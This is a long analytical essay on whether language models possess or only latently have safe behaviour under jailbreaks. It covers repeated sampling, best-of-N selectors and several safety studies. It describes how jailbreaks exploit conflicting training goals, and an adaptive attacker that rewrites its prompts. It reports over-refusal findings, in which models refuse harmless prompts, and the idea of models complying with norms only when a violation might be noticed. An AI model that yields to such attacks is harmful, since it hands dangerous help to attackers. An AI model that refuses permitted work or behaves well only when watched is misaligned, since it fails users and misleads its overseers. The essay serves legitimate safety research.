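# Is Safe Behaviour Under Jailbreaks Latent in a Language Model or Possessed by It?

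## What does it mean for a model to have safe behaviour, or to have it only latently?

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train such models to decline requests for help with serious harm, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model give an answer it was trained to withhold. The outcome often varies between attempts. Suppose someone sends a model the same jailbreak prompt ten times and gets seven unsafe answers and three safe ones. The three safe answers may show that the model has safe behaviour and the jailbreak interferes with it. They may support only the much weaker claim that anyone who keeps asking can get a safe answer from the model. Or they may be accidents that show nothing.

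### How one prompt gets both kinds of answer

Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the software picks a token, and the cycle repeats with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities along the way:

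P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A prompt x fixes a distribution over responses y. The sum of P(y | x) over all safe responses is the probability, s, that a single draw is safe. In the example, s is probably near 0.3, but ten draws are too few to estimate it precisely. Three safe answers in ten are consistent with any true value from about 0.07 to about 0.65, at 95% confidence.

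How the software picks tokens matters too. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt should give the same response every time. Otherwise the software draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the token scores by the temperature before applying softmax, so a low temperature favours the most probable token and a high one makes the probabilities more even. Suppose an answer can begin in only two ways, and at temperature 1 the opening that leads to an unsafe answer has probability 0.7 and the one that leads to a refusal has 0.3. The probability of refusal drops to about 0.16 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 0.40 at temperature 2. Under greedy decoding, the model never refuses. "Three in ten" therefore describes a model at a particular setting. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for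 a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, treat such settings as background conditions of a test, like the lighting in a room where someone inspects a vase, and not as parts of the model.

Language models learn to refuse requests through training, and Millière (2025) describes the usual sequence in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and the resulting base model has no particular disposition to refuse anything. Developers then train it on examples of instructions and good responses. Next, human raters compare several responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model further to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The resulting model declines many requests that the base model would have completed.

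In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) offer two reasons why safety training fails against jailbreaks. Developers train a model for several goals at once, and a prompt can make one of them, such as following instructions, conflict with safety. Pre-training also covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so the model can answer some requests that it was never trained to refuse. Attacks based on these ideas succeeded on over 96% of the prompts tested, though the models have long since been replaced.

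Before successes can be counted, a person, a classifier or another language model has to judge which answers are unsafe. Wei and colleagues sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers to the forbidden request, and unclear cases where the model misunderstood the prompt or went off topic. A judge with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" would probably label some of the unclear cases "safe", so it matters whether the three safe answers in the example are refusals or unclear cases.

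The attack success rate (ASR), the standard measure, is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts to which a model gives an answer judged unsafe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) ranks 32 models by ASR and takes a lower rate to mean stronger safety alignment. But the rate may not show how likely a model was to answer safely. Wei and colleagues sampled at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and used temperature 1 only as a check. Under greedy decoding, the example prompt would most likely yield an unsafe answer and count as one success for the attacker, and so would a prompt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a safe answer.

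### Two kinds of knowledge

Researchers in this area use "knowledge" to mean two different things. One is knowing what is harmful and how to answer a harmful request safely. The other is hazardous knowledge, meaning information in the model that would help someone cause serious harm.

A model can recognise dangerous questions without having dangerous knowledge, or the reverse. A small model might label every question about nerve agents as dangerous but know nothing correct about them. A base model is closer to the reverse case. Millière points out that language models encode expert material on chemistry, biology and weapons from their training data, and nothing in pre-training disposes them to withhold it.

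An attack success rate does not directly measure either kind of safe behaviour. Wei and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack got past the refusal, so they did not grade on-topic answers for accuracy, though they remark that the answers often looked informative. A confident but useless answer therefore counts as a success for the attacker. A model can also look safe because it cannot do the task at all. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that operate a phone by measuring how often a model chooses safely among the cases where it produces a relevant action. Claude Opus 4.6 chose safely in 88.0% of those cases and MobileAgent 3.5 in 31.4%, although the two performed almost equally well on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%). Across eight models, which is a small sample, general performance correlated at 0.906 with producing a relevant action but at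 only 0.239 with choosing safely.

### Four conditions

For the first kind of knowledge, the evidence sorts roughly into four conditions, from weakest to strongest.

1. Coverage: the model gives safe responses to the prompt some non-negligible probability, whether or not it usually produces them.
2. Recognition: the model can tell that the request or the response is harmful, as its answers show when someone asks, or as its activations show (the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer).
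3. Safe by default: at ordinary settings, the model usually responds safely.
4. Safe under change: it goes on responding safely when someone rewords the request, samples it many times or trains the model modestly further.

This report uses the ordering to arrange the evidence; the field has no agreed scale of this kind. The ordering is also not strictly cumulative. A model that stays safe under change is also safe by default and has coverage, but a model can refuse without having recognition, or have it and never refuse.

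A model has safe behaviour only latently if it has coverage or recognition but is not safe by default. It possesses safe behaviour if it is safe by default and remains so under the changes. The invented models below are all given the same set of harmful requests.

| Invented model | Coverage | Recognition | Safe by default | Safe under change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives three safe answers in ten; calls the request harmful when asked | Yes | Yes | No | No | Latent |
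| Always complies; calls the request harmful when asked | No | Yes | No | No | Latent, by recognition alone |
| Refuses 30% of all requests at random, harmless ones included | Yes | No | No | No | Latent, but only on paper |
| Refuses whenever a listed word appears; complies when a synonym replaces it | Yes | No | Yes | No | Neither |
| Refuses in any wording, on every draw and after light retraining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possessed |

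The random refuser is the difficult case because it meets the definition of latent safe behaviour through coverage, and its record on a single harmful prompt could look exactly like that of the model in the first row. Telling the two apart requires testing them on harmless prompts as well.

The verdicts also depend on which prompts are in the set. A model that complies with a jailbreak prompt seven times in ten may refuse the same request every time it is worded plainly. That model is safe by default on the plain request, and its safe behaviour on the jailbreak prompt is latent. It does not possess safe behaviour, because a jailbreak is, among other things, a rewording of the request.

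Other researchers make similar distinctions for abilities such as reasoning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of success. Success is effectively impossible below a tiny threshold and reliable above a much higher one, and a separate threshold for reliability keeps lucky guesses from counting as ability. A safe-answer rate of 0.3 would probably fall in the unstable region between impossible and reliable. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. It calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Bringing out an existing capability is called elicitation, and it matters a good deal whether safety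 training does this or teaches something new.

### Competence and performance

The distinction is much older than language models. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A speaker who knows that the past tense of "swim" is "swam" may still say "I swimmed yesterday".

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses examples from psychology to apply the idea to machines. Infants drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity. Yet when psychologists show them a puppet show that demands no motor skill, they stare longer at objects that float unsupported, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Firestone contrasts the infants with chimpanzees, which do not learn to speak. Their vocal tracts might have been the reason,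 so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky with human families and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone takes this failure, which remained after the obstacle was removed, as grounds for concluding that the competence was missing.

A jailbreak may hide a competence the model has, as clumsy hands hide what an infant knows, or it may reveal that the competence is missing, like the chimpanzee's grammar. Firestone's method is to remove the obstacle and test again, but this is harder here because the jailbreak is also what the model is supposed to withstand. If the model refuses once the jailbreak is removed, the test shows only that it refuses the plain request, which nobody doubted. Similarly, a student who can't hear a question through static has only a performance problem, but for a radio operator the same failure is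 a competence problem, because hearing through static is part of the job.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one success does not establish a capacity and one failure does not rule it out. It cites a base model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format, but may still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to alternative answers. By that reasoning, three safe answers in ten are evidence of a latent capacity for safe behaviour, even though the model usually answers unsafely. How much they show depends on what else affects how often the model answers safely.

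### What would it be to try to decline?

Harding and Sharadin give the most exact account of the abilities behind a model's performance. They start from an old idea in philosophy, that a person who would succeed at something if they tried has the ability to do it. They say a model is "trying" to do something when aiming at that thing best explains its output, without implying that the model has wishes or intentions. In their version, a model is able to do something if there is some set of background conditions in which its output reliably succeeds when it tries.

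They propose a behavioural test for it. The model's output should change when something relevant to the task changes, and otherwise stay the same. A model that answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, but still answer 57 when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the user has told the model to output 57 whatever the question, it gets the original sum right but fails the test, because its answer stays the same when 23 becomes 24.

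The account has to exclude luck, so Harding and Sharadin invent a model called UNIFORM, which picks each token at random and ignores the prompt. It gives every possible sentence some probability, including refusals. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of one particular twenty-token refusal is one in 10 to the power of 100, which is why the definition of coverage needs the word "non-negligible".

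They apply the account to harmful outputs. They argue that training on human preferences makes the model try to produce hate speech far less often, but mostly leaves intact the conditional "if the model tries to produce hate speech, it succeeds". One difficulty they raise is that if training were so perfect that no prompt could get hate speech out of the model, most people would say the model had lost the ability, yet the conditional might still be true. One fix, which they borrow from earlier work on human abilities, is to require that some suitable action be practically available to the model. They suggest measuring availability by the probability of the outputs that would carry out that action, which is essentially coverage.

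If the ability in question is declining, the conditional is true of almost any model that can produce a sentence of apology, because an output that aims at declining is nearly always a refusal. Even a model that refused every request would pass. The account is informative only if the ability is to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The change that matters is then replacing a harmful request with a harmless one, not rewording or disguising the same request.

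By this standard, a jailbreak is an irrelevant change that alters the output. In the example, the output often changes even when the same prompt is sampled again. A strict reading would therefore reject the three safe answers as evidence of ability, which seems too harsh, since a tendency can be real but weak. A fairer test would compare refusal rates, because three refusals in ten aren't enough to tell whether the model is responding to harm. If it refuses 30% of the time under the jailbreak, but 1% of the time when the same wording contains a harmless request, its refusals do depend on the harm, though weakly. If it refuses 30% of the time in both cases, it is the random refuser from the table.

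A deeper mismatch is that Harding and Sharadin require success only in some set of background conditions, and plain wording may well supply one. On their account, a model that refuses plain requests but gives way to jailbreaks can still have the ability to decline harmful requests. This may be true, but it is little comfort, because an attacker chooses the conditions. Safety requires success in every condition that someone might realistically bring about, and the fourth condition is a rough attempt to state that requirement. Harding and Sharadin allow for something close to this themselves. They say that a single situation may be enough to cause concern for some harmful capabilities, and they recommend reporting the model's propensity to try where frequency matters.

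### The case for looking only at what the model does

Some researchers would treat safety purely as a propensity, meaning what a model tends to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) aims to shift safety testing from what models can do to what they would do if they had dangerous tools, and it finds that general capability is largely decoupled from the tendency to act safely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) assesses a single model's capabilities and propensities separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that testers have good formal models for abilities but only crude averages for tendencies, and it builds a mathematical model that covers both. If safety is a propensity, "latent safe behaviour" starts to sound like a contradiction, just as it would be a mistake to call a shopkeeper latently honest because he is honest three times in ten.

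Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026) argue in *Norms at a Price* that training can only score behaviour that someone observes. Two models that behave identically in every scored episode receive the same scores and updates, even if one would always comply with a norm and the other would comply only where a violation might be noticed. Developers cannot distinguish the two with any amount of such data, so Baum and colleagues argue that models that have truly internalised their norms are the wrong target. They would rather build systems that have no way to commit the violation.

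Their argument is sound within its limits, and it means that calling safe behaviour "possessed" can't certify an inner commitment. Harding and Sharadin similarly concede that behaviour always leaves open what best explains it. But possessed safe behaviour, as defined above, is a claim about behaviour under a list of changes, and it covers only what has been tested.

A model's past behaviour is a finite record, so predicting its response to a new prompt requires some idea of what produced that record. The philosopher Joshua May, interviewed by UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, separates moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere argue that competence is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".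 Millière defines alignment strictly by behaviour, but still explains the persistence of jailbreaks by a missing capacity. On his account, training has reinforced shallow dispositions to respond safely to particular prompts, without any general ability to weigh conflicting norms against each other.

The seven unsafe answers out of ten are enough for a developer to decide whether to release the model this week, but they give little guidance on how to repair it. If the model gave the three safe answers because the request was harmful, light training or a rule that picks among several responses might fix most of the problem. If it refuses at random, that training would have no existing tendency to strengthen.

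## What does drawing many responses and keeping the safe ones show?

A model that answers a jailbreak prompt safely three times in ten will usually give at least one safe answer in eight attempts. Best-of-N sampling uses this by drawing N responses to one prompt and keeping the one that a scoring rule, the selector, ranks highest. No selector can return a safe answer more often than the N responses include one, and a perfect selector would match that rate.

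### The chance of at least one safe answer

Let p be the probability that a single response is safe. A single response is then unsafe with probability 1 − p, and if the draws are independent, all N are unsafe with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

P(at least one safe response in N) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

At p = 0.05, the chance of at least one safe response is about 0.34 for eight responses and 0.99 for a hundred. Almost any p is enough if N is large. A model that answers safely once in a thousand draws has a 95% chance of doing so at least once in three thousand. For eight draws to give the same chance, p must be about 0.31. Whether a probability is "non-negligible" depends on how many responses someone is prepared to draw. Asking repeatedly also raises an attacker's chance of getting an unsafe answer.

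Nobody knows p exactly, and the standard way to estimate the chance from a finite sample comes from tests of code-writing models. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, counted a programming problem as solved if any of k programs passed its tests. For safety, the same method is to draw n responses, count the c safe ones and calculate:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

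C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k responses that contain no safe one. Each group is a fair sample of k draws, so the estimate is correct on average. If three of ten responses are safe and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups and 21 contain no safe response, so the estimate is 0.92. Replacing p with 3/10 in the first formula gives only 0.83. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased. It is too low on average because underestimating p raises (1 − p)^k by more than overestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

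If all n responses are unsafe, the estimate is zero for every k, but the true p may be above zero. A model with p = 0.31 gives eight unsafe answers in a row about 5% of the time. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that n samples cannot resolve probabilities between zero and 1/n.

The draws also have to be independent, and when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, answers sampled from the same reasoning trace may not be. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts to four open reasoning models. They generated five reasoning traces per prompt and sampled five answers from each trace. For some prompts, the answers were split between refusal and compliance overall but hardly varied within a trace, so 25 answers to such a prompt amount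 to about five independent draws. If p is 0.05 and the trace settles the outcome completely, the chance of at least one safe answer among the 25 is 0.23, whereas the formula gives 0.72 for 25 independent draws.

### Why an average rate can mislead

Three models could each give safe answers half the time on average and respond quite differently to repeated sampling.

| Probability of a safe answer | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 100 |
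|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every prompt | 50% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts | 50% | 88.9% | 99.0% |
| 1 on half the prompts, 0 on the other half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Drawing enough responses from the first model yields a safe one on every prompt, but on half the prompts the third model never gives a safe response, however many are drawn. An attack success rate measured from one response per prompt cannot distinguish these two models.

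The second model is an instance of a general result. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the chance that all N responses fail shrinks exponentially with N on any one prompt, but its average over prompts can shrink much more slowly. The average follows a power law if enough prompts have success probabilities close to zero. When the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/(N + 1). They found this power-law pattern both in mathematical problem-solving and in repeated attempts to jailbreak models. At large N, the average curve mostly reflects the prompts on which the model almost never succeeds, and it describes no single prompt well.

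Real models seem to be a mixture. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) drew 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests from four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. The others got the same label all 20 times, so for most prompts p was probably close to 0 or 1. Labels varied most when it was least clear that the request was harmful. Among 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. The requests contained no jailbreaks, though, and the models refused most of them, so jailbreak prompts may well produce more variation.

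Some of the variation comes from the judge. Larsen had two judge models label the same 35,005 responses. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 2,915 of them as full compliance, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 940 of those as refusals. Errors like these matter more as N grows, because a judge's error rate enters the formula in the same way as p. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of unsafe answers, independently each time, it will label at least one of eight answers safe for 34% of the prompts that the model never answers safely. One safe label in eight is therefore weak evidence of coverage, and four or five are much stronger evidence.

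Temperature also complicates the count. Chen and colleagues found that a higher temperature helps when there are many attempts, because varied programs are more likely to include a correct one. But a safe answer is easier to produce by accident than a correct program, and a judge may count incoherent responses as safe. Larsen found the fewest fully compliant answers at the highest temperature, but suspects that many responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone.

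### Eight responses from 42 models

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) is the most direct study of safe answers among unsafe ones. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a safety policy before it answers. In the paper's version, a teacher model receives a prompt with the relevant policy and writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers remove the policy, filter out examples with unsafe answers, and train a second model, the student, to produce the reasoning and answer from the prompt alone. They paired seven teachers with six students, the largest with 14 billion parameters, for 42 combinations. The students had already been through ordinary instruction training.

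They then drew eight responses per prompt, at temperature 0.7, on three benchmarks of harmful and jailbreak prompts (DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT). For the students of one teacher, they compared the usual attack success rate, which uses a single response, with the share of prompts on which more than half of the eight responses were unsafe. A significant fraction of the prompts that got an unsafe answer in the single-response test got safe answers more than half the time.

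This is stronger evidence than coverage. If p were 0.7 on every prompt, a single draw would fail 30% of the time, but only about 6% of prompts would get a majority of unsafe answers. If the model always failed on 30% of the prompts and never on the rest, both measures would be 30%. A gap between them therefore suggests that some single-draw failures happened by chance on prompts the model usually answers safely. On those prompts, its safe behaviour isn't latent. A prompt with p = 0.3, like the one that gets three safe answers in ten, would fail about 81% of the time by the majority measure, compared with 70% on a single draw.

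Pathmanathan and Huang also asked where the unsafe answers came from. They compared each trained student with the same student before the training, which they call the base model, although it is not one in the usual sense. Their first measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two versions' next-token probability distributions differ, averaged over the text. The second, which they call latent similarity, is the cosine of the angle between the two versions' activation vectors at the last token of the response. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way.

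On both measures, unsafe responses were closer to the original student than safe ones were. They conclude that the unsafe responses are left over from the original student's behaviour, which training has not fully displaced. This is plausible, but the evidence is a correlation, and they plot the distributions for only one small student on one benchmark.

### Choosing among the eight

If unsafe answers lie closer to the original student, a selector can keep the response that lies furthest from it. Pathmanathan and Huang compared this selector with random choice and with two selectors that other researchers have used for mathematics. One picks the response with the lowest perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. The other picks the response with the highest self-certainty, which measures how sharply the model's token probabilities concentrate on a few options.

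The table gives the average percentage change compared with using a single response. A 28.2% cut would lower an attack success rate from 20% to about 14%. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU tests knowledge of academic subjects.

| Measure | Random choice | Perplexity | Self-certainty | KL divergence | Latent similarity, layer 12 | Latent similarity, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
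| Attack success: DAN | +1.5% | +26.2% | +46.2% | −19.1% | −28.2% | −42.2% |
| Attack success: WildJailbreak | −0.3% | +31.8% | +75.5% | −17.0% | −31.3% | −47.5% |
| Attack success: StrongREJECT | +2.6% | +8.0% | +87.2% | −31.9% | −35.4% | −56.3% |
| Accuracy: GSM8K | −1.6% | +5.1% | +6.0% | −29.8% | −7.6% | +7.8% |
| Accuracy: MMLU | −1.0% | +1.7% | −5.8% | −36.4% | −11.4% | +17.6% |

Picking one of the eight responses at random barely changes safety, because it is equivalent to drawing once. Selecting by perplexity or self-certainty makes the models less safe. Chen and colleagues found that selecting by confidence helped with code. One version of OpenAI's Codex model solved 37.7% of their problems with a single program and 44.5% when they kept the program with the highest average log-probability per token out of a hundred. Confidence was a useful guide to correctness there, but the students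 were often most confident in their unsafe answers. A bad selector can therefore leave the user worse off than a single draw, even when one of the eight responses is safe.

Latent similarity at layer 12 is the fairest measure of the method, because Pathmanathan and Huang picked the "best layer" for each model and benchmark after seeing the results, and they present that column as an upper bound. The gains at layer 12 were uneven. For the 14-billion-parameter student of one teacher, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 15.4% to 5.7% and GSM8K accuracy barely moved (84.3% to 82.2%), but MMLU accuracy dropped from 59.8% to 43.4%. For a one-billion-parameter student of the same teacher, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 44.1% to 49.1%, and GSM8K accuracy fell by more than half, from 31.1% to 13.9%. Pathmanathan and Huang describe the loss of usefulness as minimal, which understates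 these drops in accuracy.

The gains persisted in students that also went through reinforcement learning, at 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0% on the three benchmarks. But the results for those students show random choice raising attack success on WildJailbreak by 25%. Random choice can't cause such a rise, so either the figure is a misprint or the averages are noisier than the table above suggests.

On models with only ordinary instruction training, selecting responses by latent similarity at layer 12 changed attack success by less than 3% on every benchmark. Pathmanathan and Huang infer that the leftover unsafe behaviour may be a by-product of teaching a model to reason. An equally good explanation is that the selector misses safe answers among the responses drawn. Larsen's study included a model of the same kind, Qwen 2.5 7B, whose answers changed label on 26% of the harmful requests.

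The same classifier, Llama Guard, filtered the training examples, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning and judged the final answers. If it misses some kind of harmful answer, such answers can pass into the training data and then count as safe in the results. The selector doesn't use Llama Guard, so the comparison between selectors is less exposed to this problem than the attack success rates. A second judge would have been an easy way to check the results.

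### When a refusal hides a better answer

So far a safe answer has meant any answer that isn't harmful, which includes refusals. For many requests on sensitive subjects, an answer that is both safe and useful would be better than a refusal. Suppose a model refuses a borderline question 80% of the time, gives a useful safe answer 15% of the time and an unsafe one 5%. Eight draws will include at least one useful safe answer with probability 0.73. A judge that labels answers only "safe" or "unsafe" will give that answer and a refusal the same label, and a selector tuned to avoid harm may discard the useful answer.

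Unnecessary refusals are common. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on 1,100 prompts that look harmful but that human annotators thought a model could answer safely. GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with fewer than half. The prompts were chosen to be difficult, and each was included only if at least one model had refused it. The study also counted "safe partial compliance", in which a response deals with the question but leaves out anything harmful. DeepSeek-R1 complied with 87.5% of the prompts, and 99.7% of its responses were useful when partial answers were included.

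Some evidence suggests that drawing more responses might find a useful answer when a model refuses a harmless prompt. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) examined the five most probable first tokens for one such prompt, which Qwen3-8B refused. The most probable token began a refusal, but some of the others did not. This is only one example, and it covers only the first token. A model can start an answer and still end up refusing.

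Other results suggest that drawing more responses may not always help. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models five times on each of 12 harmless prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of the trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%, or 55 and 25 refusals out of 60. Those totals are exactly what would result if Opus refused 11 of the prompts every time and Sonnet refused 5. They don't prove that pattern, but if it holds, drawing again would have gained little. Changing the framing of the prompts did have an effect, raising Sonnet's refusal rate to 61.7% in one case.

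Developers can also train for the better answer directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. The paper shows the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. The older model o3 refused the request that sounded malicious and answered the other in full.

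Their alternative judges the answer rather than the request. First, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by this rule:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Safety and helpfulness are both scored from 0 to 1. A harmful answer with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, which gives a reward of 0.1. A limited but safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 would get 0.6. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining the refusal or suggesting something safer.

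To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They drew four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. Among responses that a grading model judged safe, the new method raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale. It also made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which ask for information that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and left safety about the same on other prompts. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version's answers more helpful than the other's 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a more cautious version of the idea, which keeps the boundary between refusing and complying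 but makes the response more explanatory and constructive.

These results show that models can learn to give better safe answers than a refusal, but not that the refusing model's less probable responses already included such answers. The four responses per prompt could have helped settle this, but the published averages don't show whether the refusing model sometimes gave a useful safe answer to a prompt it usually refused. Until someone counts those cases, the claim that a model that refuses could already give a better answer is reasonable for some prompts but unproven in general.

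### What a safe answer leaves open

Repeated sampling is good evidence of coverage, given a reliable judge and enough draws. It is much weaker evidence that the model recognises harm, because something else in the prompt may trigger the refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 without safety training to refuse harmful requests, and mixed in about 22,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The attack success rate on one benchmark of harmful requests fell from 85.7% to 1.4%, but the model also refused 95.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before this training.

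That model would look nearly perfect at any N if tested only on harmful prompts. Xue and colleagues trace the problem to harmless phrases in the harmful training requests, such as "Can you help me", which the model comes to associate with refusal. When they replaced the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones, refusals on GSM8K fell to 1.0%, while attack success rose only to 8.0%. Sampling can also fail to show that a model recognises harmful requests if the model always complies, because there are no safe answers to count.

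Best-of-N results are also weak evidence about default behaviour. With eight draws, a model with p = 0.3 gives at least one safe answer 94% of the time and a model with p = 0.9 almost always does, so the two look similar. But a single response is unsafe 70% of the time from the first model and 10% of the time from the second. Estimating the default requires the separate count of safe responses, c out of n.

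Drawing more responses to the same prompt also doesn't test whether safe behaviour survives a change of wording. Pathmanathan and Huang's selector removed about 30% of successful attacks on fixed prompts, but it did almost nothing against an automated attacker that revises its prompt based on the model's replies. For a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters, deliberative alignment training cut this attacker's success rate from 68% to 18%, and choosing among eight responses left it at 18%. For a Llama student with 1 billion parameters, the training cut the rate from 88% to 68%, and selection lowered it only to 66%.

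## Does the safety come from the model or from the selector?

Suppose a selector that recognises harm perfectly chooses among eight responses to each request from the random refuser, the invented model that declines 30% of all requests regardless of content. The selector picks a refusal if the request is harmful and an answer if it is harmless. At least one of the eight responses is a refusal 94% of the time, and at least one is an answer more than 99.9% of the time. The combined system therefore looks like a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, even though that ability belongs entirely to the selector.

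The same objection applies to any best-of-N result. If a model occasionally produces safe text, a selector that can identify it will pick it out, so a lower attack success rate may show only that the selector is good.

### How much a selector can add

A selector only chooses among N responses, so it contributes at most log₂ N bits of information per prompt. With eight responses the limit is three bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of eight, and doubling the number of responses raises the limit by one bit. It would take about 332 bits to single out a particular twenty-token refusal from everything that UNIFORM, the model that picks tokens at random, might produce. Nearly everything about a selected refusal, including its grammar and its relevance to the request, therefore comes from the model.

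A second limit concerns how far selection can move the distribution of responses. The KL divergence of best-of-N responses from single draws satisfies:

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

At N = 8 this is about 1.2 nats, or 1.7 bits. Roughly, a typical selected response is at most 3.3 times as probable under best-of-8 as in a single draw. No response can become more than eight times as probable, because it has only eight chances to appear. If a model answers safely 1% of the time, even a perfect selector can raise that only to just under 8%.

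Researchers often treated the right-hand side as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound and gives an example where it is very loose. In the example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the selector prefers one of them. The true divergence is 0.67 nats at N = 8 and never exceeds 0.69 nats (one bit), while the bound grows without limit as N increases. The bound is accurate when each response is so improbable that the N draws almost never repeat one.

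A selector that only sorts responses into safe and unsafe, and picks at random among the safe ones, behaves like the two-output case. It can supply at most log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the chance that a single draw is safe. This limit is 1.7 bits at p = 0.3 and about 10 bits at p = 0.001, so the selector has to supply more information when the model's safe answers are rarer.

These limits don't answer the objection. Whether to decline a request is a yes-or-no decision, which takes only one bit, so a selector with three bits can supply the whole decision. The limits show that selection can't get a safe answer from a model that is unable to write one, but not that the model recognises when a safe answer is needed.

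### Where the selector's information comes from

An outside reward model or safety classifier selects answers using information from its own training. When such a selector lowers attack success, the result shows that the model that wrote the answers produced some safe ones, but little else about that model.

Researchers can instead ask the same model to judge its own responses. If it reliably keeps the safe ones, that is evidence that it can recognize them. However, the question brings up harm, which the jailbreak prompt may have been written to avoid.

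A selector can also use the model's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, without prompting it again. If the confident answers tend to be the safe ones, the model's own probabilities carry information about safety. Someone still has to decide to treat high confidence as safe, but that is one decision for all prompts rather than three new bits for each. The latent-similarity selector that Pathmanathan and Huang tested is similar, because it compares a trained model only with its own earlier version.

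So self-judgment and confidence can tell us something about what the model knows, while an outside selector mostly can't.

### Training a model on its own confidence

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, report the best evidence that confidence tracks safety. Their measure is entropy, which describes how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ P(v) log P(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

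With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.61 when two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Shen and colleagues averaged H over each response that four instruction-trained models gave to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean was 0.477 for safe answers and 1.161 for harmful ones, equivalent to choosing among about 1.6 and 3.2 equally likely tokens at each step, respectively.

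They then used this gap as the only reward in reinforcement learning. The model wrote four responses to each of about 15,000 unlabelled prompts from a safety dataset, and the reward for each response was the negative of its average entropy. Training made a response more probable if its reward was above the average of the four, while a penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Nobody labelled any response as safe or unsafe. The defence rate below is the share of successful refusals, averaged over 20 jailbreak methods applied to 100 harmful requests.

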